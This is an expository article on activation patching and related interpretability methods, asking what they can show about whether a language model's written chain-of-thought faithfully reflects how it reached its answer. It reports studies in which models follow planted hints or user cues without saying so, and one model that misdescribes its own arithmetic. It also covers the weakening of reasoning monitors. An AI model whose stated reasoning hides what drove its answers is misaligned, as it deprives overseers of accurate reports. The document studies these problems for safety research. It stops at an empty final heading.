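# What activation patching can show about whether a model's reasoning is faithful

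## Written reasoning and the ways of intervening on a model

Activation patching is a way to find out which internal parts of a neural network matter for its output. A researcher runs the network on two different inputs, copies some of the numbers computed in one run into the other, and checks how this affects the output. The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Early on, researchers used it to study small tasks, such as how a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". More recently, they have applied it to the reasoning that language models write out before answering a question.

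Some safety researchers hope to supervise AI systems by reading their written reasoning. This depends on a link between the text and the model's computation. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) describe how that link could fail. A model could print "Step 2" and an intermediate result, then reach its answer through internal computation that doesn't use that step. The text alone wouldn't reveal this, which is why researchers are interested in examining the model's internals.

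### From tokens to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of "camembert", which might be split into "cam", "emb" and "ert". The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, often the most likely, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

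A model's written reasoning comes out of this loop, like everything else it writes. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks for intermediate steps before the final answer or shows the model a worked example that includes them. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* that this helps most visibly with mathematical and multi-step problems. Specialised reasoning models produce such steps by default. Once written, the steps are tokens in the input from which the model computes its answer. The answer can therefore depend on them, but it doesn't have to, because the question is still in the input too.

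Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers (36 of them in Qwen3-4B, a small open model that researchers often use for this work). The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then computes something further for each token position and adds it to what is already there. This running sum is the residual stream, a way of looking at transformers that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, the vector after layer ℓ is

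h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where the last two terms are the outputs of the layer's two parts. An activation is the set of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one token position during a run. Researchers say that a layer "reads" the residual stream and "writes" to it, which is shorthand for multiplying a vector by a matrix and adding the result back in.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network) processes each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. Attention consists of several units, called heads, that work in parallel. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that a head reads the previous layer's vectors only at its own position and all earlier ones. When the model answers, it can therefore draw on the written steps, the original question, or both.

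### One patch, step by step

An addition problem is enough to show the procedure. The one below uses numbers chosen for illustration and follows the format in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026), which patched a model with layers numbered 0 to 31.

1. Run the model on "Calculate: 52+17 = ". It answers 69. This is the source run, and the researcher stores its activations.
2. Run the model on "Calculate: 23+41 = ". It answers 64. This is the target run. The two sums must differ, and the model must get both right unaided, or a later failure might only reflect bad arithmetic.
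3. Choose a layer and a position, say layer 20 and the last position, from which the next token comes.
4. Run the target prompt again. At layer 20, overwrite the vector at the last position with the stored vector from the source run.
5. Let layers 21 to 31 run as usual on the result.
6. Read off the answer. If it is 69, the copied vector was enough to carry the source run's sum into a run whose prompt still reads 23+41.

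The choice of layer matters a good deal. An early patching study, *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023), suggested that attention in the intermediate layers brings the operands to the last position, where later MLPs add the result to the running sum. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that the two operands arrive at layers 15 and 16 in one model. Patching the last position at layer 5 of such a model should therefore have no effect, because the vector does not hold the operands yet and later layers will still bring in 23 and 41 from the target prompt.

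Step 6 used a strict test, in which only 69 counts, but many experiments use a graded one. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token a raw score called a logit. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) recommend measuring the gap between the logits of the two rival answers, scaled so that the unpatched target run scores 0 and the source run scores 1. If the logit of 69 minus the logit of 64 is −6 in the target run, +6 in the source run and +3 after the patch, the patch has covered 9 of the 12 points and scores 0.75. This scale can mislead, because a patch that only removed the preference for 64, leaving the two answers level, would score 0.5 without having carried any information about 69.

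Often, unlike in this example, only one of the two runs shows the behaviour of interest, and the direction of copying then changes what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the term "denoising" for copying an activation from the run with the behaviour into the run without it. This tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction, which they call "noising", tests whether the original activation was necessary to keep it. Dura and colleagues use denoising, copying the outputs of attention heads from a run with written reasoning into a run where the model answers straight away. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, use noising. They overwrite the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without reasoning and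 record how far the probability of the reference answer falls.

Spoiling and restoring can give different results, and Heimersheim and Nanda use OR and AND gates to show why. A model might have two routes to its answer, one through the written steps and one straight from the question. If either route is enough, spoiling the steps alone doesn't change the answer, but when both routes are spoiled, restoring either one brings the answer back. If the model needs both routes, spoiling either one breaks the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. An answer that stays the same when the written steps are spoiled is therefore weak evidence that the steps played no part.

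### What a patch leaves in place

A patch at layer L replaces a position's contents from layer L upwards. The contents at earlier layers stay as the target run computed them, and later tokens can still read them. Attention in each layer reads the vectors produced by the layer below, so at every later position, heads in layers up to and including L read the old contents, and only heads above L read the new.

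Suppose the researcher patches the position of "41" in the sum at layer 20, using the vector for "17" from the source run. If the operands have already reached the last position by layer 16, the patch comes too late and the model still answers 64. The unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the model never used the 41.

Patching written reasoning can also lose its effect in later layers. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched the tokens in which Qwen3 models state an intermediate step. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the effect on the answer had vanished by layer 20 of 36, and in a smaller model it vanished somewhere between layers 12 and 16 of 28. They explain that the necessary information from the step had by then moved to the rest of the text. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues give the same warning about their own method. When a late patch of the reasoning tokens has no effect, the model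 may have bypassed the reasoning, or it may have used the reasoning in earlier layers and moved the information to other positions. A null result at layer L rules out only that the answer still depends on those positions at that layer.

Patches in the lowest layers have the opposite weakness. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found high success rates there but notes that these patches come close to swapping one token for another. They therefore show little that an ordinary edit of the text would not. For this reason, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane lead with results from a somewhat deeper layer, the eighth. But a patch in the middle layers also lets later tokens attend to two versions of the same step, the old one in the layers below the patch and the new one in the layers above it. This combination may never arise when the model runs undisturbed.

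### Ablation and steering

Patching needs a matched pair of runs. Ablation is a cruder method that removes a component's contribution altogether. Zero ablation sets the contribution to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with the value from a run on an unrelated input. Heimersheim and Nanda find mean ablation slightly better grounded than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning inside the model. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' text, recommends zero ablation only where no contrasting pair of inputs exists, and warns that it inherently pushes the network outside its usual range.

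Ablation mainly lacks selectivity. The activation at the end of "Calculate: 23+41 = " may encode not only the sum but also that the text is in English, that it is an arithmetic prompt and that digits should come next. Zeroing the vector destroys all of this. A patch from the 52+17 run leaves the shared information largely unchanged, because the two prompts differ only in their numbers. Dura and colleagues used zero ablation to check whether the model depends on the attention heads that patching had identified. Accuracy fell, but the model also became worse at keeping the worked example in the prompt apart from the problem it had to solve. A wrong answer after ablation can come from any of these losses.

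Steering adds something instead of replacing it. The researcher picks a direction v in the space of activations and a strength α, and replaces the activation h with

h + αv

A common way to get v is to average the activations over two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. Steering is based on what Barez and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a concept corresponds to a direction and that the projection of an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. If v has length 1, steering raises this projection by α, or lowers it if α is negative. Barez and colleagues find good support for the hypothesis for some concepts, but plenty of counterexamples to the claim that it holds for all of them. Unlike a patched activation, a steered one need not match an activation from any actual run, and the researcher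 can set α very high.

### Swapping part of an activation

A full patch copies the whole vector. Often a researcher wants to change one thing that the vector encodes and leave the rest, which means patching a subspace, that is, one direction or a few. For a single direction v of length 1, with h_s from the source run and h_t from the target run, the patched vector is

h_t + (v·h_s − v·h_t)v

The patched activation matches the source run along the direction v and the target run in every direction orthogonal to v. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, describe the general method, which is to change to new coordinates, swap the chosen ones, and change back. Swapping only some coordinates allows a more specific prediction than a full patch. If some subspace holds the first operand and nothing else, swapping it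 should turn 23+41 into 52+41, and the model should answer 93, which neither run produces unpatched.

The difficulty is finding the subspace. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network of two hidden units that computes whether both of its inputs are 1. The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each unit holds a blend of the two. With a target input of (0, 1) and a source input of (1, 1), replacing the target's first input with the source's should make the network answer "true". Swapping the first hidden unit fails to do this because the two units then add up to about 1.54, below the threshold of 1.8. Rotating the pair back by 20 degrees makes each coordinate equal one input exactly, and swapping the first coordinate then produces the answer "true".

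Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns such a rotation from examples. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about the algorithm, for instance that the model stores the first operand as a separate quantity. This hypothesis gives a predicted answer for every pair of source and target inputs, such as the 93 above. DAS starts from an arbitrary rotation, swaps a fixed number of the rotated coordinates, rotates back, runs the rest of the network, and compares the output with the prediction. Gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction used to train neural networks, then adjusts the rotation to shrink the mismatch, while the network's weights stay fixed. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that yield the predicted output, preferably measured on pairs not used in the search.

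In a network that Geiger and colleagues had trained to compare two pairs of objects, DAS found a rotation that scored 100 percent, while a brute-force search over groups of units scored 60 percent. They also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. The score stayed at chance in small networks but rose above it when the hidden layer was very large. If the hidden layer is large enough, then, DAS can find a way to control the output of a network that does not implement the algorithm.

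Suppose someone overwrites the activations at a written reasoning step and the model's answer changes, perhaps to exactly what the altered step implies. This happened in the altered run, but the claim about faithfulness concerns the ordinary run, in which the model wrote its reasoning and answered undisturbed. To infer from the changed answer that the ordinary answer depended on the reasoning, we need to know what else the intervention changed and what we mean by "faithful".

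## What the claim that reasoning is faithful asserts

Written reasoning is faithful if it correctly represents what produced the answer. In practice, researchers use the word for claims of very different strength, and an experiment can support a weak one without supporting the rest. An example from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, helps to keep them apart. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, a model typically squares the legs, adds the squares to get 169, takes the root to get a hypotenuse of 13 cm, and adds 5 + 12 + 13 to get 30. Somebody who calls this reasoning faithful could mean any of five things:

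1. The answer changes when something at the reasoning positions changes. If a researcher wipes out the reasoning, the model no longer answers 30.
2. The answer depends on the content of a particular step. If the researcher replaces the 13 with 17 and lets the model continue from there, it answers 34.
3. The answer depends on that step in ordinary runs too, through the model's own mechanism. When nobody interfered, the model answered 30 because it had written 13.
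4. The text leaves out no important cause. Nothing it fails to mention, such as an answer suggested in the prompt, pushed the model towards 30.
5. The text describes the computation correctly. The model got 13 by squaring, adding and taking a root, as it wrote.

Each claim on the list includes the ones before it. Barez and colleagues set a standard close to claim 5. Under their definition, a faithful explanation must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate. It can be an idealised outline that doesn't cover every internal operation. They would also like the reasoning to be sound, but concede that faithfulness doesn't strictly require this. For example, a model that multiplied the three sides and said so would be describing its reasoning faithfully, even though its answer was wrong.

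### Where one claim holds and the next fails

Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Pfau and colleagues in which a row of dots in place of reasoning helped some models with problems they had previously failed, especially after training designed for this. Removing the dots changes the answer, so claim 1 holds, but claim 2 fails because the dots have no content for the answer to depend on. The dots probably help because the extra positions let the model do more computation.

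Claim 2 can also fail for a single step even when the rest of the text affects the answer. In an example that Barez and colleagues take from Arcuschin and colleagues, a model miscalculates the hypotenuse as 16, then writes that it will add "the hypotenuse length of 13" and gets the right perimeter. The answer plainly didn't come from the 16. Tests of the reasoning as a whole would miss this, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that most tests assess either the reasoning as a whole or the whole model.

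The difference between claims 2 and 3 is harder to see from outside. Right triangles with sides of 5, 12 and 13 are common in textbooks, so a model might already have the answer, 30, by the end of the question and write out the derivation anyway. If a researcher then changes the 13 to 17, the model might add up the numbers now in the text and answer 34. The step would then determine the answer in the altered run even though it played no part in the ordinary one. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. It also cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, which makes claim 3 more plausible for a long calculation than for this triangle.

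To separate claims 3 and 4, Barez and colleagues add the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt. A model may copy the 32 into its last step and give it as the answer without saying where it came from. They count this as a failure of dependence, since the written steps weren't the fundamental reason for the answer. That seems too quick, because the model may well have taken its answer from the sum it had just written. A researcher could check by correcting the 32 in that step and seeing whether the answer returned to 30. If it did, the written steps could have helped produce the answer and still have omitted the source of the error.

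Claim 5 fails if the model recalled the 13 without using the squares and root. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. As Barez and colleagues report, the model partly used something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying digits, as in school arithmetic. The model gave this explanation afterwards, so it isn't an example of reasoning before an answer, but it shows that a plausible description of a computation can be wrong.

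### Hints that the text doesn't mention

Most of the evidence against faithfulness concerns claim 4, and it comes from experiments that add a known influence to the prompt and check whether it appears in the written reasoning. In one version of a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, as Barez and colleagues describe it, the correct multiple-choice option in the prompt was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often then picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The written reasoning gave arguments for the chosen option and never included the pattern. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) used explicit hints, such as a line giving the answer as C. When the models followed the hints, the hints appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning about 25 percent of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's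 about 39 percent.

Newer results vary much more. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than size did. The rate also depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

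Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, used a stricter test. They gave 15 open-weight models cues about a user's preferences, such as political leaning, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, rather than just naming the preference. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue arrived through a tool, such as an email search, than when the same words appeared in the user's message. The gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rate also fell when the model had to infer the preference from raw material instead of reading a summary. A model that reports its hints well in a standard test may therefore do much worse as an agent, where much of its information arrives through tools.

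A hint experiment can refute claim 4 but can't establish it. If the hint changed the answer and the text doesn't mention the hint, an important cause is missing. If the text mentions the hint, other causes may still be missing. Neither result shows whether the answer depended on the written steps, a limitation Gema and colleagues note about their own measure.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, build their reply to the sceptics on this last point. They first reproduced the bleak result. In small models, at least 80 percent of the answers that followed a hint came with reasoning that didn't mention it. They then took these supposedly unfaithful texts and replaced each with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20 percent of the answers, and in one it changed 60 percent. In another test, they took reasoning that a model had written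 under a hint attributed to a Stanford professor and inserted it after a prompt without the hint. The hinted answer became more likely, although the reasoning didn't mention the professor. So part of the hint's influence had passed through the text. (*Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that such influence builds up as a slight bias over many sentences.)

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, which results from compressing a distributed computation into a short narrative. To support this, they sampled many texts per question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 samples and the professor hint, one model did so on almost 90 percent of questions. The other two small models stayed below half, and for hints hidden in metadata or visual marks, extra samples barely helped. Their automatic judge of whether a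 text mentions a hint was also weak, with a precision of 36 percent and a recall of 31 percent, although the tests of dependence gave the same results when they kept only texts containing none of the hint's words.

The reply succeeds for claim 2. Reasoning that omits a hint can still affect the answer, so calling it "unfaithful" is misleading if readers take the word to mean "irrelevant". The reply does little for claim 4, because a mention of the hint in another sample doesn't help someone who reads only one. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) unintentionally adds to the case for keeping the two claims separate. In its test, Qwen3-8B acknowledged hints far more often than a distilled DeepSeek model (89.4 against 54.3 percent), yet its answers shifted less when access to the reasoning was blocked. The paper attributes this to a bias in the blocking measure,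 and a gradient-based measure did rank the models as expected. But if mentioning the causes of an answer and depending on the written reasoning are separate properties, the models' rankings on the two need not match.

### What this means for monitoring

Developers increasingly use a second language model to review an AI agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, and to block harmful actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in this but warned that it would miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity might be fragile. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported, based on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

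A monitor doesn't need claim 5 to be true, because it can catch a plan to cheat from one revealing sentence even if the rest of the text describes the computation badly. Omissions are more dangerous. Gema and colleagues ran two monitors on their transcripts, and both did worse in the conditions where models more often followed a cue without recording the decision. Claim 3 also matters, because a developer who believes that the model must reason in the text to carry out a complicated plan can take some reassurance from a clean text, but the text offers none if it has no effect on what the model does.

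### Another score called faithfulness

Researchers who patch activations also use "faithfulness" for something unrelated to written reasoning. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, define it as

(patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

where each term is the logit of the clean run's answer, and "clean" and "corrupt" are other names for the source run and the target run. This is the scale from 0 to 1 that Zhang and Nanda recommend, applied to one logit instead of the gap between two. The score measures how much of a behaviour the patched component restores.

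Wong and colleagues used the score to study how models pick a letter in multiple-choice questions. Their prompts end just before the letter, so the model writes no reasoning. A perfect score of 1 does not show whether written reasoning is faithful. From here on, "faithful" refers only to the five claims.

### Three kinds of causal evidence

Whether a patch supports claim 3 depends partly on what kind of evidence it provides. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability research by computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. The paper's example is refusal, where a model declines to carry out a harmful request, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around refusal.

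| Rung | Question | What an answer supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | Researchers can decode refusal from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
| Intervention | Does overwriting these activations change refusal? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the result extends to new jailbreaks |
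| Counterfactual | For one prompt that jailbroke the model, which change would have caused refusal? | This change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change works on other inputs |

Some striking results about written reasoning are on the lowest rung. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) trained probes, small models that predict something from activations, to tell whether a language model was going to switch to a hinted answer. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as a monitor that read the full text afterwards. This suggests that the hint had largely decided the outcome before the reasoning began. But activations that predict a switch needn't cause it, and a tendency present at the start could still affect the answer through the written reasoning.

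A successful patch shows that changing a component is enough to shift the output, on average, over the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues note that researchers often go on to call the component "the mechanism", which is a stronger claim, because other pathways might produce the same behaviour. They examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They classified the claims by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure reflects wording more than how many findings are wrong.

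Claim 3 is on the top rung, since it concerns what the model would have answered in this same run if the step had been different. In one respect this is easier to test in a language model than in a patient or an economy, because a researcher can repeat the run exactly and change one thing. But it is hard to decide what to hold fixed. Suppose the researcher changes the hypotenuse to 17 but leaves the next line, 5 + 12 + 13 = 30, unchanged. The model may then answer 30 from that line. If the researcher lets the model rewrite the line, it may answer 34. Both are legitimate counterfactuals about the same run, and a researcher who reports only one could misjudge how much the hypotenuse mattered.

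### The argument from a patch to claims 2 and 3

Suppose a researcher runs the model on a second triangle, with legs of 8 and 15, a hypotenuse of 17 and a perimeter of 40. The researcher copies the activations at the 17 into the first run, at the position of the 13, and lets the model finish. It answers 34, which is 5 + 12 + 17. To get from this result to the claim that the model's reasoning is faithful, the researcher needs five premises:

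- P1: The intervention changed the intended variable and nothing else that bears on the answer.
- P2: The model processed the altered state with the mechanism it uses in natural runs.
- P3: The rest of the system kept working as before.
- P4: The researcher described the cause at the right level.
- P5: The effect ran through the reasoning and not around it.
- Conclusion: The answer depends on the content of the step (claim 2), and it does so in ordinary runs (claim 3).

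P1 is doubtful because the copied vector comes from a run on another triangle, and may carry information about that triangle's legs or perimeter as well as its hypotenuse. The model's exact answer is evidence against a copied perimeter, which should have produced 40. Many experiments report only that the original answer became less likely, which could happen whether or not the vector carried anything besides the hypotenuse. For P1 to hold, a patch has to meet the formal conditions that philosophers of causation have worked out for an intervention that changes only its target.

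After the patch, the run contains legs of 5 and 12 with a hypotenuse of 17, a combination that no correct derivation produces. The model might handle it by a route it never takes on consistent text, and if that route happens to lead to 34, P2 is false. P3 fails if the patch changes how other parts of the model behave, for instance if later layers compensate for the missing contribution. The researcher would then be studying a reorganised system instead of the original one.

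P4 concerns what caused the answer. If "17", "seventeen" and "√289" all lead to 34, the cause is the length, however the model wrote it. If only the digits work, the cause is something closer to the token, and "the model uses the hypotenuse" claims too much. P5 is most in doubt when a manipulation acts on more than one position. For example, steering the whole run towards larger numbers could raise the written hypotenuse and the final answer separately, and it would look as though the first had caused the second.

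P1, P4 and P5 tie the changed answer to the content of the step, as claim 2 requires. Claim 3 requires P2 and P3, which extend the finding to runs without an intervention. If any premise is false, the reasoning may still be faithful, but this experiment no longer gives a reason to think so.

Even with all five premises in place, claim 4 stays open. Patching the hypotenuse tests the influence of the hypotenuse, while claim 4 covers everything that might have influenced the answer, including causes nobody has thought of. Jia and colleagues look for a test that needs no list of suspects. They call reasoning complete if, once the reasoning C is known, the prompt P gives almost no further information about the answer A:

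I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

This test detects influence that bypasses the written reasoning, but it can miss influence that enters the reasoning without being acknowledged. If the false line in the prompt leads the model to write 32, and the model then takes its answer from what it wrote, the prompt gives no further information about the answer once the reasoning is known. The reasoning then passes as complete, although it never mentions the line that caused the mistake.

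Claim 5 requires evidence about how the model arrived at the 13. A researcher could patch the squares, 25 and 144, and see whether the hypotenuse changes to match. If the model writes 13 regardless, it may have recalled the number instead of calculating it. Barez and colleagues think shortcuts like this can be detected only from inside the model, because the text reads as perfectly coherent. But patching the squares is another intervention, so its result counts for or against the model's account only if the same five premises hold.

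## Interventions that change more than their target

P1 is the claim that the patch changed the intended variable and nothing else that bears on the answer. Careful experiments alone can't guarantee this, because it's hard to state exactly what P1 requires. The best attempts come from philosophers who explain causation in terms of manipulation. In their view, if X causes Y, then changing X is a way of changing Y. They soon found that only some ways of changing X are a fair test of whether X causes Y.

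### Woodward's four conditions

Falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings a storm. The reading predicts the storm without causing it. Moving the needle by hand should show this, since the weather won't change with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes how this test can go wrong. If the experimenter looks at the air pressure first and sets the needle to match, low readings still come before storms. In another example, a drug has no effect of its own, but giving it to patients makes them better through a placebo effect.

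James Woodward, a philosopher of science, proposed conditions that rule out both cases. In these conditions, I is the manipulation, X is the variable the researcher wants to change, and Y is the outcome.

- M1: I alone sets the value of X, and the usual causes of X lose their influence on it.
- M2: I doesn't affect Y by a route that bypasses X. The placebo effect breaks this condition.
- M3: Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X. The experimenter who checks the air pressure first breaks this one.
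- M4: I leaves all other causes of Y as they were, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y.

A manipulation that fails M2 or M4 is fat-handed, meaning that it changes other things along with its target.

In the triangle example, activations for a hypotenuse of 17 replaced those for 13. I is the patch and Y is the answer, but X could be either of two things. If X is just the vector at that layer and position, the patch meets all four conditions, and comes closer to the ideal than most experiments do. It replaces one line of the computation with a constant and leaves every other line alone, which is almost exactly how Judea Pearl defines an intervention.

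But in the argument from a patch to faithful reasoning, X has to be a different variable, the hypotenuse as the model represents it at that step. M1 is already uncertain for this variable, because the legs are still represented at earlier positions and layers above the patch could use them to restore the 13. Steering satisfies M1 less well, because it adds αv to the existing vector, so the old value keeps some influence.

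M3 is the easiest condition to satisfy. A researcher can repeat the same target run with and without the patch, so the difficulty of the question can't explain a difference between the two answers. M3 still matters when a study compares different patches. If the researcher puts altered steps into hard problems and unaltered ones into easy problems, the model might have gotten the hard problems wrong anyway. Assigning the patches to problems at random solves this.

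That leaves M2 and M4, and both fail if the vector holds anything besides the hypotenuse that affects the answer. The patch then brings in other information that affects the answer without going through the hypotenuse, and it also removes whatever the target run had stored in the same place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody can check such conditions without some causal knowledge. Here the researcher needs to know what else in the vector affects the answer, but not whether the hypotenuse does, since that is what the experiment tests.

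### Total cholesterol and impaired concentration

An intervention can be ambiguous because of the variable it targets. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, imagines a trial in which one group of patients keeps a high level of total cholesterol through diet and another keeps a medium level. The medium group is 20 percent less likely to develop heart disease. But total cholesterol has two major components, HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which promotes it. A medium total might consist of medium amounts of both, or of a little HDL and a lot of LDL, and the second mixture could be far more dangerous. The result therefore doesn't establish that lowering total cholesterol protects the heart, and the manipulation would be ambiguous even in a trial with no confounding or random error.

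"The content of the step" could be a variable of this kind. Many different vectors might represent a hypotenuse of 17, since the model can arrive at it from different triangles and in different wordings. If one of these vectors leads the model to answer 34 and another leads it to answer 30, setting the hypotenuse to 17 has no definite effect. On the reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as most natural, "if X were set to x, Y would be y" is true only if every intervention that sets X to x, in the relevant circumstances, leads to y. A patch from a single source run tests only one of these interventions.

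Dong adds that whether a manipulation is ambiguous depends on the effect in question. Total cholesterol may be a good variable for some other health outcome. Similarly, vectors that lead to different perimeters might be interchangeable for a cruder outcome, such as whether the next token is a digit.

Psychologists have long faced this sort of problem. They might want to know whether negative thoughts cause anxiety, but they can't change only the thoughts. Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, argues that interventions on psychological causes are typically fat-handed in this way. They are also soft, which means they influence a variable without fully determining its value. And it's hard to find out afterwards what an intervention did, because this would require measuring all the psychological variables it might have changed.

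In *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (2024), Eronen explains why such measurements are unreliable. A valid measure must at least be an effect of what it measures, as a thermometer reading is an effect of temperature. "Impaired concentration" fails this test because patients use the phrase for a blank mind, intrusive thoughts and drifting off topic, which probably have different causes and effects. A questionnaire score might reflect any one of them. Statistical methods such as factor analysis, which look for a small number of hidden variables behind many correlated answers, don't show which, because different causal structures can fit the same data equally well.

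A researcher working on a language model is much better off than a psychologist in some respects. A patch completely overwrites the vector, so it isn't a soft intervention like therapy, at least at that layer. The researcher also knows exactly which numbers changed and can study a single run. Psychologists mostly have group averages, from which they can infer little about any one person.

The researcher still has to measure whether changing thousands of numbers altered, say, how certain the model was. A probe trained to detect certainty may instead respond to hedging words or unusual tokens. "Certainty", like impaired concentration, could also be several different things. The probability that the model gave to the 13, how well the 13 fits the earlier lines, and the model's tendency to go back and check might each affect the answer separately.

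### What else the vector may carry

By the middle layers, the vector at the 13 contains information that attention has gathered from earlier text, along with whatever the model has computed for predicting the text to come. Apart from the hypotenuse, a copied vector might therefore bring along:

- Position, such as the fact that the token stands in the third line of a derivation. If the source derivation was shorter, the model may continue as though the working were almost finished.
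- Format, for instance that lengths are in digits and in centimetres. A mismatch could lead the model to convert units or to round.
- Certainty. After an uncertain step, the model might recalculate, or fall back on an answer it had formed while reading the question.
- A plan for later text. The source run might have been about to add up the sides, while the target run was about to check the square root.
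- A partly formed answer. The source triangle has a perimeter of 40, and the model may have begun to compute this before writing it.

Any of these could change the answer even if the hypotenuse had no influence. Position and format are easy to hold constant, because the researcher can use source and target texts with the same wording and number of tokens. Certainty, plans and partial answers are harder to hold constant, because they depend on the numbers in the problem, which the researcher wants to vary.

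A toy model shows how badly this can mislead. It answers a multiple-choice question about the triangle with legs of 5 and 12, and the options are 30 and 34. Its vector at the reasoning step has only two entries, the hypotenuse x and a certainty c between 0 and 1. The gap between the logits of the two options is

logit(30) − logit(34) = 10c − 5

The hypotenuse doesn't appear in this formula. When certainty is above 0.5, the model outputs the familiar answer, 30, and below that it outputs the other one. In the target run, the step reads 13 and certainty is 0.9. The source run uses a less familiar triangle, with legs of 8 and 15, so the step reads 17 and certainty is only 0.2.

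| Hypotenuse in the vector | Certainty in the vector | Logit gap | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (unpatched target) | 0.9 | +4 | 30 |
| 17 (full patch) | 0.2 | −3 | 34 |
| 17 (only the hypotenuse changed) | 0.9 | +4 | 30 |
| 13 (only the certainty changed) | 0.2 | −3 | 34 |

The full patch alone would misleadingly suggest that the model uses the hypotenuse, because it changes the answer from 30 to 34, which is 5 + 12 + 17. The other two patches show that the model doesn't use it. The activations at the step affect the answer, which is the weakest of the five claims about faithfulness, but the step's stated content has no effect. Someone reading the text would learn nothing about why the model chose its answer, because the text doesn't mention the certainty.

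More data wouldn't help. Suppose the researcher patches 100 altered steps and, for comparison, 100 correct steps from other runs. The model often assigns a low probability to a wrong step, so certainty might be below 0.5 in 80 of the altered steps and only 10 of the correct ones. The answer then flips 80 times in the first group and 10 times in the second. This difference is large and repeatable, but it comes entirely from certainty.

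### When changing the content means changing the activation

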